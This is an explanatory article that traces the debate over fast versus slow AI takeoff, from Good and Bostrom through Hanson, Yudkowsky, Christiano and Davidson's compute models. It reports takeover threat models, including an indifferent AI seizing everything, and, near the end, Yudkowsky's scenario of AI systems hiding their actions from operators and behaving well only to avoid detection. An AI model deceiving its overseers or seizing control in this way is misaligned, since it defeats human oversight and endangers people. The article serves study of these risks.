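# Fast or slow AI takeoff: how quickly AI could go from human-level to far beyond

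## 1965 to 2014: The intelligence explosion, the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and Bostrom's Superintelligence

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The speed matters because governments and researchers can watch for trouble and correct it during a takeoff that lasts decades, but will have only the safeguards they built beforehand if it lasts an afternoon.

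Discussions of takeoff often conflate three questions: how long it lasts, whether progress accelerates steadily or jumps well above the past trend, and whether a single project pulls away from everyone else or the whole economy speeds up together. The answers can vary independently. Smooth growth might still finish within a year, and a jump might carry AI only part of the way to superintelligence. The traditional labels blur these distinctions. A fast or "hard" takeoff is too short for society to adapt, but older writers usually pictured it taking minutes to days, inside one project. In a slow or "soft" takeoff, slightly weaker AI has already changed the world before superintelligence arrives.

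### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied a specific mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, proposed putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and predicted an "explosion" from that point. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

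1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought it unquestionable. Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault because they follow largely from the definition. Step 4 also requires each better designer to keep finding improvements of a worthwhile size. If every machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as its predecessor improved on the machine before, the improvements would never stop, but their sum would never exceed twice the first one. Good's argument also leaves open whether a round of redesign takes an hour or ten years.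 It begins with a machine that already outdoes everybody, so it doesn't cover how AI gets that far.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the 1959 lecture, he had already named the alternatives as utopia or the extermination of the human race, and recommended giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

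Later authors, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, called Good's idea the technological singularity, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The word has caused some confusion because people also use it for any great economic speed-up, while Vinge meant something closer to an event horizon, a point past which humans can't predict what will happen. According to *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec both preferred a soft takeoff to a hard one because they thought it would be safer and easier to engineer. It is unclear who coined the terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist most closely associated with hard takeoff, said in 2008 that the idea wasn't his and credited Good.

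### The 2008 debate

That disclaimer came during a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly gains ability.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them, keep the main results to itself, and start competing only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He then offered the nearest real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could speed the making of better computer tools, and ran a skilled team on that plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer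 professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding, and the team had displaced nobody. Hanson explained that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as the few large ones, and that small insights accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

The example drew on Hanson's reading of economic history, in which growth had shifted to a much faster rate three times: with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In a magazine article of the same year, excerpted by Econlib (2008), Hanson estimated that a new transition like the past two would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, so an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months.) With either range, "slow" is a poor description of Hanson's view. Yudkowsky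 recognized this, remarking that most critics rejected the "fast" part of the scenario, whereas Hanson rejected the "local" part.

Hanson expected the gains to be shared because information leaks. He argued that humans gained an enormous lead over other animals because no chimpanzee could copy a human innovation, while farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so their leads were far smaller. He expected machine intelligence to arrive first as whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces a scanned human brain, and could not see how the leading project would get much more than a year ahead. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

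Yudkowsky divided history differently. Natural selection built the human brain, and people then developed writing, science and industry, but none of these rebuilt the brain. All the accelerating progress on record has therefore come from brains that stayed much the same. If an AI finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and itself relies on such an algorithm, it can install the new one and take on the next problem with an improved mind. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

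Yudkowsky illustrated the mathematics with a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum each year, so the total is y = mt, a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Human knowledge had already grown at an accelerating rate while the brain stayed the same. If the output improved the brain too, Yudkowsky expected one of two results. The process might die out, as when a programmer runs an optimizing compiler on its own code and gets a single gain of perhaps 50%. Otherwise it should blow up, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." Gradual improvement between these extremes would require diminishing returns that offset the feedback almost exactly.

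Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) said that no mathematics could predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff, and one reader asked how he could then rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can doubt an asteroid will pass through a small keyhole without being able to plot its path, and that the range of speeds humans would find comfortable is a very small keyhole. This answer is persuasive if all speeds are about equally likely at the outset. But a commenter pointed out that they are not, because people do the work on an AI until it is very capable, and it still depends on the human economy for parts after that, which ties at least its early progress to the pace of human work.

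Yudkowsky argued that gains would stay local because AI programs in 2008 had such different architectures that no one could transfer what one program had learned to another. An AI could modify its own code far more easily than it could sell the modification to a differently built AI, so improvements would compound where they arose. He allowed that this would change if the field changed drastically, but argued that an economy of AIs trading improvements would still shut people out, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain.

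Hanson's best reply was to test the theory against history. If changes in the process of discovery drive growth, the great accelerations in growth should coincide with inventions such as writing and the scientific method, but they match poorly. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without setting off an industrial revolution. Hanson added that an AI able to rewrite itself would not necessarily know which rewrites would help. When Yudkowsky objected that he had never meant to predict the dates of historical speed-ups, Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the next change in the process of discovery to cause one.

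Yudkowsky's best reply was that Hanson's data were not relevant to the case, because every point in the series came from human brains running at one speed. Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart any cleverer, so the improvement did not feed back into the intelligence that produced it. Yudkowsky argued that an observer extrapolating trends from a lifeless universe would have failed to predict life. He also cited the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees to humans as a hint that small changes in design can have large effects. Hanson conceded part of this. He agreed that creatures who knew only the Earth before humans might have lacked the evidence to forecast them, and he put the chance that his own series of growth modes would fail to continue at a quarter to a half.

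Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a good objection to the other's evidence, but they were arguing about how much further improvement an improvement in AI yields, and neither had a measurement of that.

### Returns as a chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor from uranium and graphite in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

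The same arithmetic can be applied to AI improvements instead of neutrons. If one gain in AI ability makes possible k further gains of the same size, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. For k below 1, this sum is 1/(1−k). It is 2 at k = 0.5 (the case of halving improvements above), 5 at k = 0.8, and 100 at k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A small, smooth rise in k can therefore turn a process that stalls into one that does not, which is one reason steady inputs do not guarantee steady results.

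The speed of the reaction also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes. Fermi's pile had k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate or "prompt" neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, but the generations are much shorter with prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff corresponds to the prompt case, in which an AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and so benefits without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

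Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle," k is well below 1 because each further step in performance takes exponentially more effort, so an AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that return to the original 1,000 raises the next return to only 6.915, and the process practically stops there. In an "intelligence combustion," k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually while no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion," prompt k is far above 1.

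The nuclear pile proves nothing about AI, as Yudkowsky himself said. Fermi could calculate beforehand, almost to the layer of bricks, when his pile would go critical, but nobody knows nearly as precisely how hard it is to improve a mind. Treating k as fixed is also a simplification. k may fall as researchers use up the easy gains, so an explosion could begin and then stop at a level the arithmetic does not determine.

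### Bostrom's formula

The best-known treatment of the subject is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes, hours or days for a fast one. Institutions have time to adapt to a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the outcome could be fixed before almost anyone notices anything unusual.

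To reason about which to expect, Bostrom wrote:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply the effort. Past a certain point the AI supplies most of it, and optimization power then grows with the AI's own intelligence, I. How fast the AI improves from there depends on recalcitrance.

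Suppose recalcitrance is a constant, c. Then dI/dt = I/c, and intelligence grows exponentially, I = I₀e^(t/c), doubling every 0.69c. Suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, as c/I. Then dI/dt = I²/c, and the solution is I = I₀/(1 − I₀t/c), which becomes infinite at the finite time t = c/I₀. With I₀ = 1 and c = 10 years, the two cases compare like this:

| Years elapsed | Intelligence, constant recalcitrance | Intelligence, recalcitrance falling as 1/I |
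|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no finite value |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Neither curve contains a jump, and an observer would have some trouble telling them apart for the first five years. The formula stops applying before the curve reaches infinity, because physical limits would intervene. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion.

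The speed of takeoff therefore depends on recalcitrance, which Bostrom could not measure. The effort put into computer chips grew over time, so the steady exponential gains of Moore's law don't establish that recalcitrance fell as chips improved. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that in a range of industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles in less time than costs halve, so growing input may account for the progress. It also gives a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise, which is that returns to optimizing a system often diminish as effort accumulates. Bostrom nonetheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, partly because a large stock of computing power might already be available for an AI to use.

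### One power or many

Bostrom cared about the speed of takeoff chiefly because it affects whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. That depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. If the front-runner is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, it has a superintelligence before any rival has begun takeoff. If takeoff lasts thirty years, a six-month lead matters little, and several projects go through the transition side by side. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

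Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, argued that one power could win even without a self-improving AI. He suggested that a government could scan the brains of a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, creating a workforce more united in purpose than any human cartel has been. Hanson found this far-fetched because human projects leak secrets, twins quarrel, and ideologues split into factions.

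Hanson's deeper worry was that talk of winner-take-all technology could be self-fulfilling. He argued that people will see any new technology as a total war if they expect their rivals to treat it as one. Yudkowsky accepted this for technologies of moderate steepness, where competitors who share their advances can keep anyone from dominating. But he thought a single discovery in AI might give its maker the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared their advances until then. An AI indifferent to people would take that option because it would gain more by seizing everything than by trading.

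Their advice differed accordingly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that people cannot count on restraining or correcting the first strongly self-improving AI once it exists, and that its goals may determine the future of life that began on Earth. They concluded that researchers must solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse, before anyone builds such a system. If minds turned out to improve too slowly for one of them to take over, Yudkowsky's fallback was to try for a constitutional order among emulated people, run by majority vote, because he thought unrestrained competition would also be a disaster.

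Hanson wanted developers to seek profit within existing systems of property and law, and to come to depend on one another, rather than prepare for a war that the preparation might start. For cases where one party might still pull far ahead, he recommended strengthening whatever narrows the gap between competitors, such as shared standards and information leaks. He also proposed a three-year study of a "multipolar" world, one with many competing powers, in which AI grows out of a relatively steady accumulation of software.

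## 2018 to 2021: The case for continuous progress

Hanson had doubted that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy and the military balance. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement was mostly about this earlier period. He expected weaker systems to change the world radically before powerful AGI arrived, and believed his opponents thought some factor would make those systems far less useful.

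"Slow takeoff" is an awkward name for this position, which holds that AI will make a large difference sooner. Yudkowsky disputed the word "sooner" in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he comments on the essay section by section and then debates Christiano. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so AI's large effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence, and later by calendar date.

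### A test in world output

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement checkable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, which Christiano took as normal, output would double in about 23 years. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41% a year).

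Christiano guessed that AI able to produce 50% annual growth would come years, not months or decades, before AI able to produce 100% growth. His "slow" takeoff could therefore count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

An economy can pass this test and still appear to grow explosively. World output over the past 10,000 years has roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling tends to take less time than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classes such trends as "continuous, but fast," and notes that the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Christiano saw AI as a continuation of the same curve, with faster growth.

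### Four arguments for a jump

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and diverged recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have built power stations and reached the Moon. If a few evolutionary changes produced that difference, adding one more ingredient might turn an AI system of little use into one that outperforms everybody.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness, not usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is optimizing can change abruptly. In a passage reproduced in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he added that evolution cannot select for skills that only a distant descendant will need, and that it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains enormously. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so they should find the partly useful designs that evolution passed over. The research group AI Impacts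 argued similarly in a catalogue of arguments from the same month, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. If someone did optimize for human-like success, the group argued, an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain could probably be humanlike and only somewhat less capable. The group also suspected that humans owe much of their success to language and shared innovations, and less to individual intelligence.

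Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter what evolution was aiming for. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also design nuclear plants, and it took relatively few genes added to an ape. He concluded that there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability." He granted that developers who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve. The chimpanzee case shows that a small change in design can add a great deal of capability. It leaves open whether AI developers will find a valuable halfway version first, which depends on facts about AI.

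The second argument concerns hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that a new AI method could use at once. AI Impacts distinguished the computation needed to search for a working design, to train a system of that design, and to run it. If searching takes far more computation than training, and training far more than running, then whoever finds the design already has the machines to run a vast number of copies. The group replied that a new audio player can spread quickly to millions of computers without causing a jump, because on each one it replaces a slightly worse player. Human-level software in 2018 would have been an exception, because it would have been far better than anything those computers were running. In that case, though, the jump would come from the discovery, and the spare hardware would amplify it.

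Christiano argued that if some sum buys an AI that could take over the world, half that sum would almost certainly have bought one six months earlier that could radically transform it, and the owner would have collected six months of "absurd profits." Yudkowsky objected that this argument assumes half the training gives something like half the result, that rivals have comparable technology, and that developers can control their most powerful systems well enough to use them. He remarked that "before you can evolve a human, you can evolve a Homo erectus," but *Homo erectus* did not do half of what humans have done.

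The third argument is that AGI requires only one missing insight. Christiano thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology, and observed that AI applications so far had depended little on key insights. He asked for clear examples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), DeepMind's AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins). He said AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained few ideas new to AI. He added that no one had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

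Christiano replied that spending on Go programs had jumped as the work passed from lone programmers to a large DeepMind team. He expected that plotting playing strength against research spending would have nearly predicted the result, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail. Progress on a neglected problem can be sudden once someone funds it. By the time AGI is near, he argued, the leading lab will be competing with an industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research, and few cheap gains will be left. AI Impacts added that society has discovered many simple things without many jumps, so a jump remains unlikely even if intelligence rests on one simple algorithm.

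The fourth argument is that self-improvement crosses a threshold. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with his reactor comparison, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But crossing it doesn't have to make takeoff fast. If each generation took a month of research, doubling at a factor of 1.001 would take 58 years.

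Christiano described the crossing as a changeover from progress driven by people to progress driven by AI. At some point, AI would make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research. He suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the time kept halving, the whole series would finish within a year of the first doubling, without any jump. But he thought AI's contribution should overtake the human one when the two were about equally fast, and he saw no reason for this to wait until AI could double its ability in ten seconds. He expected AI's impact at the changeover to take roughly a year to double.

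Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary scale. He suggested that the corresponding interval for AI might be a month, or an hour. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely in one case, where people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

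### The record of past technologies

These arguments rely heavily on what is normal for technology. AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and measured its size in the years that trend would have taken to reach the same level. For example, the strength of chess programs jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years of progress. The group said it used judgment to decide how to extend each trend.

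It considered only natural measures that people wanted to improve and were working on. It avoided needlessly specific measures, since miles per dollar for one brand of scooter is more likely to jump than miles per dollar for all scooters or for transport in general. It also excluded the first appearance of anything, because the step from zero to one is infinitely large on this scale and happens with every invention.

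On the measures that remained, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years by 2018. It knew of several other likely cases and had not finished looking. The verified jumps involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster airplanes. The group concluded that the base rate, meaning the chance of a large jump before considering anything special about AGI, is extremely low. Converting five cases into a probability per year requires knowing how many trends and years were searched, so "low" is about as precise as this count allows. Because jumps are measured in years of past progress, a modest improvement in a stagnant field can equal decades of progress, which is why rocket cars are on the list with nuclear weapons.

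Another argument for a jump is that steady technical progress may cross a threshold where its value rises sharply, as when slowly improving boats can finally reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that people invest more when they can foresee such a gain. If a gun were worth a hundred times more once its bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and the cost would offset most of the gain in value. Nuclear weapons fit this account, since they jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts called its reply theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supports it. The reply also applies only when investors can foresee the threshold.

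AI Impacts argued that excluding first appearances would not exclude AGI, even though AGI would be the first of its kind, because any new ability important enough to revolutionize the economy would also cause a jump in something older and broader, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It found none of the arguments for a large jump near AGI convincing enough to put the chance above the base rate, but it considered the question open. It would have raised its estimate if recent AI had shown a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve.

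AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) also checks Christiano's test against history. It looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. There appear to be two. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000. The other was probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, although the estimates for that period are sparse. By this standard, even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would be rare but would have precedents, though economists can only roughly reconstruct output for both periods.

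### The 2021 exchange

By September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought that recent progress in AI supported his view. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's expectation of smooth, specialized progress. Christiano said that any predictions he could derive from Yudkowsky's views for 2015 to 2020 were "much more wrong than right." He thought that Yudkowsky exaggerated how far AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had departed from the trend. He also expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks.

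Yudkowsky and Christiano interpreted OpenAI's newly released Codex, a system that writes computer code, in opposite ways. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly, at a surprisingly high level of ability. Christiano thought it was still not useful and was following the normal course of a technology, in which the first version arrives somewhat before it matters and then improves with every increase in scale. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and a very significant speed-up in programming before any takeoff.

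Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the last years before superintelligence would look like. Christiano pictured Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and annual spending on AI and hardware research rising from perhaps $110 billion in 2021 to trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the final technology might not have even 10% of its effect, and he considered the opposite assumption the main flaw in Christiano's essay.

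Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find things to bet on, despite disagreeing about so much. Yudkowsky made confident claims about what happens once AI is well past human level, but few about the years before. He asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of output for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a "cool thing" to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. The problem with betting on the economic test itself was that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the world was about to end.

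They did find one difference, over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for the best pre-university students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level at a contest from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6. Because Yudkowsky's forecast was twice Christiano's, a gold medal would earn him one bit of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI reached gold-medal level, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. Christiano said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

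In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) within the time limit, for 35 of 42 points, and that IMO coordinators had graded its work. OpenAI announced the same score. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold resolved to "yes," with Christiano's confirmation.

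Yudkowsky had made the better forecast, but *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says the outcome was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem 6. Luck also played a part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was one of only three since 2000 that the US team's coach had rated at the top of his difficulty scale. Christiano had warned in 2022 that one contest over four years was fairly likely to suit machines.

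The result is also only weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous. Christiano had noted beforehand that theorem proving had attracted little investment and offered almost no trend to extrapolate, so even a startling success there would not contradict his claim about crowded, well-funded fields. The result surprised two people to different degrees, which is mainly evidence about their forecasting.

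### Output as a measure

Christiano chose world output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. But AI could become decisive before this shows up in world output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is about to dominate.

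Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and doubles every three months, while the rest grows at 3% a year. World output then rises by about 4% in the first year and 26% in the second, and nearly quadruples in the third. Output does not double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grows smoothly and exponentially throughout.

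Yudkowsky distrusted the measure for a more political reason. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold back much of what technology could do. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval and production take most of the time, and an AI able to build houses would still need permission to build them. Economic output could therefore stay on trend while laboratory prototypes moved far ahead of anything on sale, until an AI was powerful enough to bypass these obstacles. Christiano expected deployment delays to shrink gradually as AI became more powerful.

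Takeoff can therefore count as fast under this test either because AI's abilities jump or because they improve steadily but businesses and governments adopt AI late. If the four-year doubling of output never happens, Christiano will have been wrong about the economy but may still have been right that AI's abilities grew continuously.

### Learning from weaker systems

If progress is continuous, the problems of very powerful AI should appear first in weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable. Researchers can try a safety method on one generation and fix its failures before the next. Governments may also get warning shots, meaning accidents or misuse serious enough to prompt action but too limited to be fatal. Christiano expected policymakers to have time to understand AI and respond to it. He still thought preparation was needed, because the process might take only a few years and the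 world would be changing very quickly. A sudden jump in capabilities would favor different plans. AI Impacts noted that a decisive strategic advantage for one party, or a single momentous deployment, arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the case for preparing for either outcome depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

Yudkowsky doubted that the lessons would carry over. He said that before any AI can hide its actions completely from its operators, one will be able to hide 95% of their meaning. That weaker system will do nothing suspicious because it expects to be caught. An even earlier system, with only a partial grasp of its situation, will learn to avoid whatever its operators detect as bad, and they will probably be pleased with how well it behaves. In this scenario, ability rises smoothly, but behavior changes abruptly once an AI can reliably hide its actions, and tests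 on the weaker systems will have produced reassuring results.

He was no more hopeful about warning shots. Although Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, governments still let regulators work slowly and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. A disaster can also happen without a smaller one of the same kind coming first. Even if someone had flown a small plane into a building and killed 100 people before September 11, 2001, he argued, the world would have responded less, relative to the death toll, than it did to September 11.

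## 2023 to 2026: Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the last years before superintelligence without a model to calculate how long things would take under their assumptions. In 2023 Tom Davidson built one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using economists' equations relating research spending to technical progress. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year.

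Davidson calls this period takeoff, although it ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. He thought the bigger disagreement was about AI's progress to human level. Even the starting point, automating a fifth of workers' tasks, would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since workers earn about half of the $100 trillion that the world produces annually.

### The size of the gap and the speed of crossing it

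Davidson measured the climb in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find algorithms that need a tenth of the computation, every chip counts as ten. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three numbers: the efficiency of the software, the operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. The duration of takeoff is the size of the gap divided by the speed at which this product grows. Davidson built up his estimate in stages:

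1. He guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of tasks. Anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him.
2. If only people do the research, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold once the largest training run cannot claim a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At the average pace, crossing the gap takes eight years.
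3. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years.
4. Letting AI do part of the work shortens it to about five.
5. Drawing the uncertain inputs at random, many times over, gives a median of about three.

AI begins to speed up its own development long before it can replace a whole researcher. AI that handles some of the tasks in chip design or machine learning frees people to work on the rest. Software and hardware then improve faster, the next training run has more effective compute, and the resulting AI handles more tasks. The random draws shorten the estimate further because AGI may be easier to build than Davidson's best guess, which limits how wide the gap can be, and because research may be easier to automate than other work.

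Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for what the simulation left out, such as sudden jumps and delays in deployment. He gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than about four months, 20% for less than about ten months, 50% for less than three years, and 80% for less than ten years. He warned that these odds were "still massively in flux." He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, because AGI would expand the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

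In the simulation, ability rises smoothly with research effort, yet a tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than ten months. Suppose the gap is only tenfold and the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI chips. A company that raises its share to 20% crosses the gap just by spending money, without any new ideas. Progress can therefore be continuous and still too fast for Christiano's four-year doubling of output to come first.

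The gap is the least certain number in the model. Davidson based it on evidence from biology and machine learning, which he said could only weakly inform it, and each extra factor of ten in the gap adds about two years at the pace of human research. He also attributed progress to software and computing power, leaving out data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their test covered only the first stage of training, at a small scale, but it suggests that leaving out data matters.

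### When software improves software

New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest feedback would come from AI improving software alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They argued that progress would speed up at once, because a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is harder to predict.

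That depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. It is a version of the returns Yudkowsky asked about in 2013, but one that people can estimate.

To double efficiency once more, researchers must multiply their cumulative input by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

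| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

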